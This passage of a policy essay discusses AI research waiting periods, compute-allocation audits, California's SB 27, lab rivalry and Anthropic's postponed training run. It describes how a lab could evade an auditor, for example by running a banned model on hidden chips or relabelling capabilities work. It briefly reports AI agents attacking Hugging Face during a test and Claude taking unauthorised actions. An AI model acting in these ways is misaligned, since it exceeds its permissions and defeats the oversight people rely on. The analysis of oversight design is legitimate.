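| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 64% is equivalent to about 900 jobs the size of mchen's in two weeks. Adding the 2% that feeds back into training gives 66%, which is presumably why Dean and Larsen use that figure elsewhere for the same lab.

They suggest that labs publish such a breakdown every two weeks, twice as often as SB 27 would require. Labs would also publish the chip-conversion ratios, an estimate of the error, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the research that supposedly does little for capabilities. Besides computing, SB 27's reports would cover what the lab's frontier models can do and include staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work.

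Dean and Larsen would first have labs include the figures in the safety framework that large developers must already publish under SB 53, California's existing law on frontier AI. They would then move the figures to a document that carries real liability, such as the company's financial disclosures. A chief executive who could be punished for a false figure has a strong reason to make sure it is right, so the company would do some of the checking itself. This wouldn't stop executives who were willing to lie, or staff who hid what they were doing from the executives.

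The outside auditor's job becomes much harder once a limit is in force. A lab that has to cut its share of capabilities research from 66% to 15% could gain a great deal by calling that research something else, while a lab without a cap gains little. Its staff may start to classify doubtful projects as harmless, even if nobody decides to cheat. Random samples help up to a point. If a tenth of the computing power behind the supposedly harmless projects were going to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

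Dean and Larsen accept that their basic system is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if a lab had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of the lab's total computing power, a lab that reported 15% might really be using 21%. Software progress would then run at about 60% of its earlier speed instead of 51%, by the formula Tadepalli uses, so the cap would still have most of its intended effect.

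### Why a ban on one model means checking every chip

A waiting period seems easier to check than a cap because the auditor only has to find out whether one particular model has done any research, but that model could run on any of the lab's chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland argues that almost any limit on research can fail in two ways. The lab can mislead the auditor about what the visible chips are doing, or it can do the forbidden work on chips the auditor doesn't know about. Even an accurate log of 95% of the lab's computing power would not show what the other 5% was used for.

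An audit error that hardly matters under a cap could make a ban ineffective. Hiding 6% of a lab's compute would add only six percentage points of research under a cap, but it might be all the lab needs to get around a waiting period. At a lab with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could run a very large number of agents. The new model could plan experiments on those hidden chips, and older models and human staff could then run the experiments on chips that the auditor checks. Every job the auditor saw would comply with the rule, even though the ideas came from the banned model.

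The auditor therefore needs an inventory of the lab's chips as well as a log of their use. Purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity bills could help show whether the log is complete. With a registered fingerprint of each model's weights, as annawang proposes, the auditor could identify which models were still in the waiting period, but the fingerprints wouldn't reveal a copy running on a machine outside the log.

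SB 27 makes the auditor's job harder by letting labs sell a model during its wait, because the auditor has to separate customers' use from the lab's own. Some customers might also be doing AI research whose results end up back at the lab. A chip log can help if it links accounts to the jobs they start. Lifland points out that a lab could also use another company's public model for its research, which its own records might not show clearly. Addressing that calls for cooperation between companies, or for a rule that also covers models a lab buys access to.

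A law could avoid some of these difficulties by restricting only large training runs, which are harder to hide than a few thousand agents at work. Lifland objects that researchers would keep improving their methods while they waited for permission to train. The unused improvements would accumulate and produce a sudden jump once training resumed, and a foreign government could steal them in the meantime. He also thinks a ban on training runs would require checks on all of a lab's data centres, since any of them might hold a secret run. He has medium confidence in these arguments. They are convincing on the main point, but they don't show that every rule must be equally precise, because a regulator who wants to slow research by roughly half can tolerate errors that would make a strict ban fail.

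### Evaluators at the next desk

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with roughly an employee's access and can notice what the lab's records leave out. The evaluator could read internal messages, ask a researcher which model designed an experiment, and hear about a shortcut in conversation. No evaluator could follow thousands of jobs a day, so the chip logs would still be necessary.

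California may get both, because SB 27's companion bill, AB 1, would put state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on the same day as SB 27, with the Secure AI Project and Encode AI as co-sponsors (*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The bill would rewrite SB 53, and Mowshowitz notes that it would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Developers would have to assess and deal with that risk before using a model in-house. The bill would also strengthen protections for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to expose a scheme that a lab's managers don't know about.

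Inside access gave METR useful evidence for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An evaluator checking a waiting period would need the right to report a violation to the state even if the lab considered the details confidential.

A lab that chooses and pays its own evaluators can decline to renew the contract of one it finds difficult. If the state assigns evaluators, it removes that threat, but it has to find people who understand frontier research and don't already work for a frontier lab. Becker said the cost of independent evaluation under SB 27 was still being worked out.

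At the federal level, labs have so far made only voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check against.

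Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The commitments Reuters lists do not include a waiting period, but companies that have already given auditors desks, accounts and access to records would find it much easier to comply with one.

### Should officials be able to stop internal use?

Amodei's essay outlines a law with five elements. Labs would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also include measures to pace the frontier and "speed limits" meant to stop full RSI, one of which is the waiting period. Separately, the federal government could block a lab from using a dangerous model in-house, even if the lab had no plans to release it.

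A waiting period applies automatically, while a power to block works only if an official learns of the danger and acts in time. For example, a regulator who learned about Mythos Preview from its system card in April would have been six weeks too late to stop Anthropic's staff from starting to use it. A power to block therefore depends on either requiring labs to notify the government before internal use starts or having evaluators at the lab by then. A compulsory wait would also help by giving officials time to decide.

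Secrecy about a model also complicates the legal process. Amodei wants a well-defined process that rules out secret decisions, but a public order against an unreleased model would tell rivals that the model exists and perhaps what it can do. The government could publish the order and its legal reasons but withhold the technical evidence, though this would create a milder version of the problem with Anthropic's redactions.

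AB 1 contains a state version of this power. According to Newsweek, the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. This would complement SB 27, whose waiting period would apply to every covered model, harmless or not, because the emergency power could stop a model that turned out to be dangerous even after its wait ended.

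### Washington or Sacramento

A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years after it became law. As of early December, nobody had formally introduced it. Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development. A limit on how labs use models to build their successors seems an obvious example of such a rule.

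There is a good case for putting a waiting period in a single national law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can usually satisfy three reporting laws by writing a longer report. Three waiting periods with different timing rules and definitions would be much harder to comply with, because a lab develops a model once for the whole country. Researchers in New York and San Francisco might be allowed to start using the same model on different days. A national law would also cover frontier labs that a state law might miss.

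But the federal bills would not necessarily replace California's waiting period with one of their own. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists requirements that include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. These would help to check a waiting period but would not create one. If Congress overrode state law and passed only rules like these, no American law would stop labs from using a new model to work on its successor.

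Supporters of the California bills doubt that Congress will act soon enough. Bonta said he was "not holding [his] breath", and Mowshowitz thinks that calling for a federal bill instead is no longer credible. A year earlier, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

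If Congress passed the draft in mid-2027, its three-year override would last until mid-2030. Kaplan expects people to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors, so states would have no say for most of that period. Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states require more, or override a state's waiting period only once a federal one of at least the same length is in force. The second option would spare labs from conflicting waiting periods without leaving a time when none applies.

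## Can one lab wait while its rivals go on?

Until a law like SB 27 takes effect, a lab that waits does so by choice while its rivals carry on. Anthropic's 14-day wait is an example. Waiting slows the lab somewhat, and whether it gives the rest of the world any extra time depends largely on how far ahead of its rivals the lab was.

### What a lone delay changes

Suppose the leading lab is on course to build some dangerous kind of AI, and its nearest rival would get there a number of days later. The leader then slows down and the rival doesn't react. In that case:

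days the world gains = the leader's delay or its lead, whichever is smaller

Once the leading lab has used up its lead, waiting longer changes which lab builds the AI first but not when it is built. In Gould and Bostock's simulations, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The table applies those figures to a single lab.

| Leader's original lead | World gains from a 14-day wait | Leader ends up | World gains from a 60-day wait | Leader ends up |
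|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 7 days behind | 30 days | 96 days behind |
| 90 days | 37 days | 53 days ahead | 90 days | 36 days behind |
| 180 days | 37 days | 143 days ahead | 126 days | 54 days ahead |

A slower leader may slow its rivals too, because they train models on its public answers, hire its staff and copy approaches that it has shown to work. If a rival loses one day for every four that the leader delays, a 126-day delay by a lab with a 30-day lead gains the world about 62 days, instead of the 30 it would gain if the rival didn't react. But the delay might also speed the rival up, by bringing it customers and researchers who would otherwise have gone to the leader. Nobody has good figures for either effect.

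A lab that waits may lose sales and its place at the frontier. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged this risk, according to Lotz. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, that a lab may lose little by waiting, because a lab that hurries has more setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had by then set OpenAI back weeks to months. The company had also notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved.

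A steadier pace could well avoid some of that, but a waiting period alone might not. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and labs may test new models during a waiting period.

### Racing to the top

Amodei wants Anthropic near the front because he thinks other labs will imitate it. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a lab shows that a responsible practice is workable, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes other labs to adopt it. He stresses that the term does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

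Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This mechanism probably works best for practices that are easy to copy. A rival can adopt a published safety technique with little effort and may improve its product by doing so, but every lab that adopts a waiting period loses some research time. A company might publish a risk report after losing a few recruits, but it would have to lose many more before it agreed to keep its best model out of research for two months.

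Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension. A leading lab can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, but its lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that a lab in second place can still raise rivals' standards by example, though less powerfully. If so, a lab that falls a few weeks behind by waiting would still have influence.

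Example-setting is only part of Amodei's plan. In his September essay, Amodei set out three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier lab takes in embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this alone. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
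3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

The evaluators come first because they make the other two steps easier to verify. A rival has little reason to believe that Anthropic is waiting 14 days, let alone 60, unless someone independent can check.

### Fourteen days alone, sixty by law

In his November essay, Amodei asks lawmakers for a wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. According to Häggström, Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström finds this indefensible. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome.

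Häggström's argument depends on Anthropic's wait also delaying the catastrophe, which it does while Anthropic is ahead. But Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and a 60-day wait could delay Anthropic's arrival at superintelligence by about four months. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the last 36 days of that delay would give the world no extra time unless rivals also slowed down. Häggström could answer that Anthropic would at least not be the company that ended the world. Anthropic's staff have reason to care about that, but it does little for everyone else.

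So there is a respectable case for not adopting a wait of 60 to 90 days alone, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose 14. Interpolating between Gould and Bostock's two results suggests that a lab with a three-month lead could wait roughly 40 days with each new model and still arrive no later than its rival. Anthropic may have wanted a margin for error, since no lab knows exactly how far ahead it is. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the company to end up with less than a month of lead, and even the 14-day wait could then use up all of it.

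A lab can want a law stricter than its own conduct without being hypocritical, just as a factory owner can support a pollution limit for the whole industry without first installing the most expensive filter. But the comparison works only if the lab really campaigns for the law, and Anthropic's legislative record is mixed. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

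### Should a careful lab stop anyway?

In the autumn of 2026, people who mostly agreed about the dangers of AI argued over whether a careful lab should stop without waiting for anyone else. The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument on 31 October with *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), where he coined the abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He uses it for the view that companies worried about alignment must stop even if others race on, that their worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should restrict AI without waiting for others.

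Alexander would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. Plan C is for a world without a global pause. The most safety-minded companies would stay as far ahead as possible until they were about to build superintelligence, then pause together for as long as their joint lead allowed. They would use this time to do alignment research with their very advanced models, which he calls "burning the lead". They would release a superintelligence, hopefully an aligned one, just before a less careful company could overtake them.

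He concedes that Plan C is dangerous, but he objects to SURA because he thinks a careful company that stops today gives up Plan C while raising the chance of Plan A very little or not at all.

Whether careful labs should stop alone depends partly on how likely Plan C is to work, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the chance of a global pause is 20%, things go well 80% of the time with a pause, and Plan C works 40% of the time without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 48%. If careful labs stop alone and Plan C's chance of working falls to 30%, their example has to raise the chance of a global pause to 36% to keep the overall chance at 48%. But if Plan C would work only 10% of the time, and stopping cuts that to 5%, the chance of a pause has to rise only to about 25% to make up for the loss. Anyone who thinks Plan C is nearly hopeless should therefore be much more willing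 to support stopping.

Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepted Alexander's best point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that a large share of the good outcomes therefore come from Plan C, but disputed the trade-off. He argued that people raise the alarm when they leave a lab and publicly explain why, and he expected reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he was unsure. He also argued that the burden of proof is on the builders, who need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

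Mowshowitz is most convincing about small steps, such as a few public resignations. It's harder to see how Plan C could still work if a leading company stops, or if most of its alignment researchers leave and their colleagues continue without them. He concedes that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C in this way.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, offers a way to limit the loss. One lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and moves staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If other labs don't follow, it resumes. A six-week pause of this kind could shorten the lab's lead by about six weeks at most, far less than Alexander's version of SURA would.

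A rival that knows the pause is temporary may just wait for it to end. The lab would also have to decide, probably on ambiguous evidence, whether its rivals' response was good enough. Irving sees the same difficulty in promises to stop only if others stop, and points out that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. He therefore argues that a conditional promise isn't always easier to get from a company than an unconditional decision to pause.

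Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected on moral grounds. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) draws on an idea from Alexander's own older writing, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Buterin argues that Plan C fails this test because it amounts to saying that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys, and that we should therefore build it first. A cruder nationalist who wants America to dominate AI would end up doing the same thing.

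This objection is also practical. If every lab adopted Plan C and considered itself the careful one, they would all race to build a lead, and none would have much of one to use up. "Stop if the others stop" does better on Buterin's test, because if every lab followed it and could see what the others were doing, one lab's pause could lead to a general one.

Alexander replied that a mutual pause was his first choice and a pause among the careful companies his second. If neither happens, he sees no duty to surrender. Pace (2026) reproduces his comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander wants mutual nuclear disarmament but wouldn't ask one country to give up its bombs while its enemies keep theirs, and he thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms.

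Pace answers with his own comparisons. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises a private army to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The two sets of comparisons differ over whom the weapon endangers. Ukraine's artillery is unlikely to endanger Ukraine. Pace's comparison is closer if an unaligned superintelligence is about as dangerous in Anthropic's hands as in anyone's, while Alexander's is closer if Anthropic's care makes a large difference. The moral argument therefore depends heavily on how far good engineering can reduce the risk, a technical question on which the evidence is poor.

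A waiting period doesn't satisfy Häggström, who sides with SURA, and a supporter of Plan C might object that it uses part of the lead too early, before the models are good enough to help much with alignment. But a 14-day wait uses little of the lead at first and more as research speeds up, so most of the use comes near the end, when Alexander wants it.

### OpenAI would limit the level, not the speed

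OpenAI's leaders had called for slower progress before Anthropic adopted its wait. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The company's fullest statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, came out on 30 November, under the names of Altman, Brockman and the company itself. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title, quotes the two principles they propose:

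- There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people".
- Before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds, a lab should have to demonstrate that it has sufficient safeguards.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. OpenAI wants a limit because it believes humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment.

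This is more ambitious than a waiting period in one respect, because OpenAI's first principle would rule out some levels of AI, at least for a time, while a waiting period lets AI reach any level eventually. But the principle doesn't specify a number. Downes considers it a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a little harsh, since the second principle resembles the conditional rules in labs' existing frameworks. Still, a lab could endorse both principles without changing anything it does.

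OpenAI refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss, so a limit based on it alone would miss gains from post-training.

Google DeepMind's known commitments are narrower. Neither its Frontier Safety Framework nor Google's promise to hire an outside auditor sets a waiting period or a limit on speed. Parrack names Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk among the technology leaders who have called for pacing, but names nobody from Google.

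### When an agreement might be illegal

If the chief executives of three labs agreed to keep their new models out of research for 60 days, they might break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint decision to develop better products more slowly could look like such an agreement. A lab that waits alone runs less legal risk because it has agreed nothing with its rivals, but its delay is also less effective than a joint one.

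Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could hold safety talks. Altman answered that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Competitors can say or do similar things without agreeing to, so the subscribers will probably need more evidence than essays. Still, the suit gives every lab a reason to be careful about what it says to the others.

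Altman is right about much of safety work, because a lab needs nobody's permission to admit evaluators, publish its tests, move staff to alignment or wait 14 days. Amodei's request concerns what a lab can't do alone, including any agreement to wait 60 days if other labs do the same. Such an agreement would solve much of the problem in the table above, because no lab that signed it would fall behind the others that did.

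A formal antitrust exemption looks unlikely to win easy support. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on this opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would offer only limited protection, because customers can still sue even if the Justice Department tells companies that it doesn't intend to challenge their plan.

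A law requiring the wait would avoid most of these difficulties, because each lab would be obeying the government instead of a pact with its rivals. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly lobby for a law, even one that would limit competition among them. This gives Anthropic a good reason, besides its own commercial interest, to ask for a wait of 60 to 90 days through legislation rather than a private agreement.

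### Can America afford to wait?

An American law would solve the problem only among American labs. Amodei himself says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and some American technologists go further and say that any delay helps China. They argue that America leads by only a few months, and they fear that whoever gets the best AI first will use it to pull further ahead.

Parrack thinks they are looking at the wrong lead. Forethought estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack therefore estimates that the American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally good. Cotra's formula gives a similar figure, the square root of 3.5.

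An invented example shows how much extra time that could give American labs. Suppose that at full speed they are 12 months from a dangerous capability, and that China needs four months to reach today's American level. If China then takes 1.9 times as long as American labs would at full speed to cover the remaining distance, it arrives after 4 + 1.9 × 12, or about 27 months. American labs could therefore take about 15 months longer than planned without China getting there first. The lead that people usually talk about accounts for only four of those months.

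The same figures suggest how strict an American rule could be. Dean and Larsen's example lab spends 66% of its computing power on capabilities research. If its Chinese counterpart spends the same share, the American lab could cut its own share to about 19% before its research became slower than the Chinese lab's. It would be about a tenth slower under the 15% cap and very slightly faster under a 20% cap.

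Parrack adds that a country can use chips for more than research. If China spent half its computing power on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China (8.5 units to 0.5). The United States could then run far more AI workers in its economy and in defence, even if the two countries' models were equally good. Pacing would also give American labs time to improve their security, which matters because a lead in methods is worth little if spies can quickly copy it.

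Parrack considers three ways this argument could fail. In one, China pools its chips in a single project while American labs stay separate. Suppose China has five equal labs with one unit of computing power each, and the leading American lab has 3.5. A merged Chinese project would have five units and could overtake that lab, although the United States would still have 45 in total. American labs could respond by pooling their own resources, but the government would first need to remove the antitrust obstacle.

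Export controls might also fail. They restrict China's access to advanced chips, and the nine-to-one ratio depends on them. If the ratio fell to four to one and the gap between individual labs shrank in proportion, the American lab's research would be only about 1.25 times as fast, and the 15 months in the example would fall to about seven. Amodei wants to keep the controls while he seeks cooperation with China, and Mowshowitz lists three bills that he backs for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

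The third danger is that the United States misjudges its lead and China gets ahead. Having nine times as many AI workers helps a lot if the two countries' models are about equal, but much less if China's model is far better, since nine mediocre hackers may be no match for one brilliant one. A country that paces itself would therefore need good intelligence about Chinese progress and a rule it could loosen quickly. A waiting period fits that need because it is easy to shorten, unlike selling chips or losing researchers, which a lab can't reverse in a week.

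### A longer delay needs China

Even if Parrack is right, the slowdown may be shorter than some people want. America can slow down without losing only until the point when China would get there by itself. In the example, that leaves 15 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary, and complains that Amodei's November essay hardly mentions one.

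Parrack and Lifland mostly answer different questions. Parrack asks whether the United States has room for some delay, and it seems to, if export controls hold. Lifland asks whether that delay would be long enough to make superintelligence safe, and nobody has shown that it would be.

Whether China would agree depends partly on how dangerous its leaders think the race is. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. A small calculation shows when that could be true. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 5 points, winning the race safely at 10 and a catastrophe at −100. If p is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, then racing against a rival that holds back is worth:

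10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

This is more than 5 only if p is below about 4.5%. A government that puts the danger at 1% would be tempted to cheat on an agreement, but one that puts it at 10% would not. Even the worried government might race if it expected the other side to race anyway. So both countries need to believe in the danger, and each needs some way to see what the other is doing.

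josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, makes a similar case that a slowdown by one country doesn't work, and surveys the ways in which each could check on the other, some of which don't need the other's cooperation. The public might accept such a deal, at least in America. In a poll that josefely cites, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast.

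So far, cooperation between the governments extends only to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Unlike a treaty, a hotline requires neither side to give anything up. In a treaty, two governments that barely trust each other could probably agree more readily on a cap on research computing than on a waiting period, because a few hidden chips would do less to undermine the cap.

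## How do the labs discuss and make these decisions?

Labs make most timing decisions in private and announce some of them later. For example, the public learned of Anthropic's 14-day wait from an essay by its chief executive, after the company had decided. Outsiders learn about the discussions from executives' essays, staff posts, open letters, leaks and occasional outside reviews.

### How far to trust each source

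Executives' essays are fairly reliable about what a company has done. If Anthropic secretly started pretraining in December after promising to wait until January, many employees would know. Investors could also sue over a false statement, because Anthropic's shares have been trading since 19 November. Essays are much less reliable about motives. Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He knows the company's history better than any outsider, but he wrote the essay to persuade Congress to pass a law.

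Companies publish internal data too, but they choose which figures to release, and outsiders have to guess what caused them. When OpenAI published its usage figures in September, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that spending on AI per researcher had risen sharply in late July. His best guess is that staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra around then. If so, they had it for up to about six weeks before the public did. But a higher spending limit or a new coding tool could have caused the same increase. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the date staff got access, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

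Posts by named employees are good evidence of what those people believe. Turing Post reports that in September, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance was above 10% within the next decade. The post got more than 115 million views. Turing Post rightly complains that he didn't explain how he reached the figure, so the post is weak evidence about the size of the risk. But it shows that a senior employee could say this in public and still lead alignment research at Anthropic two months later.

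Leaks better reflect the arguments people have at work. But worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones, and readers can't judge an unnamed source's seniority or motives.

Outside reviews are the most valuable evidence, because reviewers can compare what managers say with internal records. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one such review, METR's November report on Anthropic, led many people to expect RSI sooner. But the company decides what to redact, and reviews arrive late. For example, METR's verdict on the risk from Anthropic's models as of July came out on 20 October. Reviews also deal mostly with models and safeguards, and contain little about who argued for what. Detailed outside accounts are still unusual enough to make news. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*,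 presented a report in October as a rare look at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working on self-improving AI while they warn of its dangers.

### Why Anthropic postponed a training run

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is the best-documented of these decisions. The company had planned to start the run in November, but on 30 November Amodei announced that it would wait at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

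Security is a natural reason to delay pretraining. A model's weights become worth stealing during the run, so a lab that wants better security needs it in place before the run is far along. Alignment is also a reason, because a lab's choice of pretraining text affects what the model learns about how AI systems behave, and a lab that wants to change the text afterwards may have to pay for the run again. This reason is less obvious because labs do most alignment work in post-training.

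Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. The Associated Press quotes him as saying that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he also ruled out a credible concern that such an incident had happened. The denial covers only this delay. Anthropic had reported several incidents since July, and by September it had paused some training because Claude had taken unauthorised actions. Those events may well have persuaded managers that the company's standards were too low, even if none directly caused the November decision.

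Another possible explanation is a rumoured breakthrough at Anthropic in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that people in the industry were discussing it over the weekend before the essay, though the company had not confirmed it and some experts thought the claims overblown. On 5 December, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Amodei's denial of a security incident could be accurate even if the finding made his colleagues more worried about theft, but no public evidence shows that it influenced them.

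The date of the decision would help to explain it, but the public accounts don't give one. Anthropic must have decided by 24 November, when Mills published a company spokesperson's reply that mentioned a delay to pretraining. Five days earlier, the company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. It is unclear whether managers decided before or after the offering.

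They were also under pressure from critics. Nolan reports that days before Anthropic's market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on RSI. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards self-improving superintelligence. The delay was a good answer to such critics, but the stated reasons for it could still be true.

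### Moving the people who build the models

The staff transfers are stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the essay's wording, because they took people off other work. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Fortune (2026). In the autumn it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely. Most came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). By 30 November the company was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included several of its most senior capabilities leads.

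Moving product engineers probably did little to slow the next model, since they build what customers use. The later transfers took people from the teams that make models more capable, which could slow research while they are away. If the senior leads are still working on safety in January, Anthropic will have fewer people to run the training it postponed.

How much this slows the company depends on what share of their former teams these hundred people made up. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the size of those teams, so the share could be a half or a tenth.

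The delay has no fixed end. Amodei said that Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop. This is a weak conditional rule because the condition is the managers' own satisfaction. A stronger rule would set a test in advance. For example, the company could hire hackers to try to steal a dummy set of weights, and start the run only if they failed. Even if the real standard is that demanding, outsiders will see only whether the run begins.

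The company also hasn't disclosed who argued for or against the delay, or what the chips reserved for the run are doing in the meantime. The use of the chips affects how much time the delay gains. If researchers are using them for experiments, the delay may gain even less than the two or three days that Lifland's simulation suggests. If the chips are serving customers, the company is earning money from them during the wait and isn't using them to get ahead.

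Investors may also influence these decisions. Reuters interprets the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended as a sign of investor pressure. That is plausible, but Amodei also has his own reason to keep the wait short, since rivals are making progress. The 7% rise in Anthropic's share price after the announcement is poor evidence of what investors want, because it happened on one morning, less than two weeks after trading began, when people were also discussing a possible breakthrough.

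### What a thousand employees asked for

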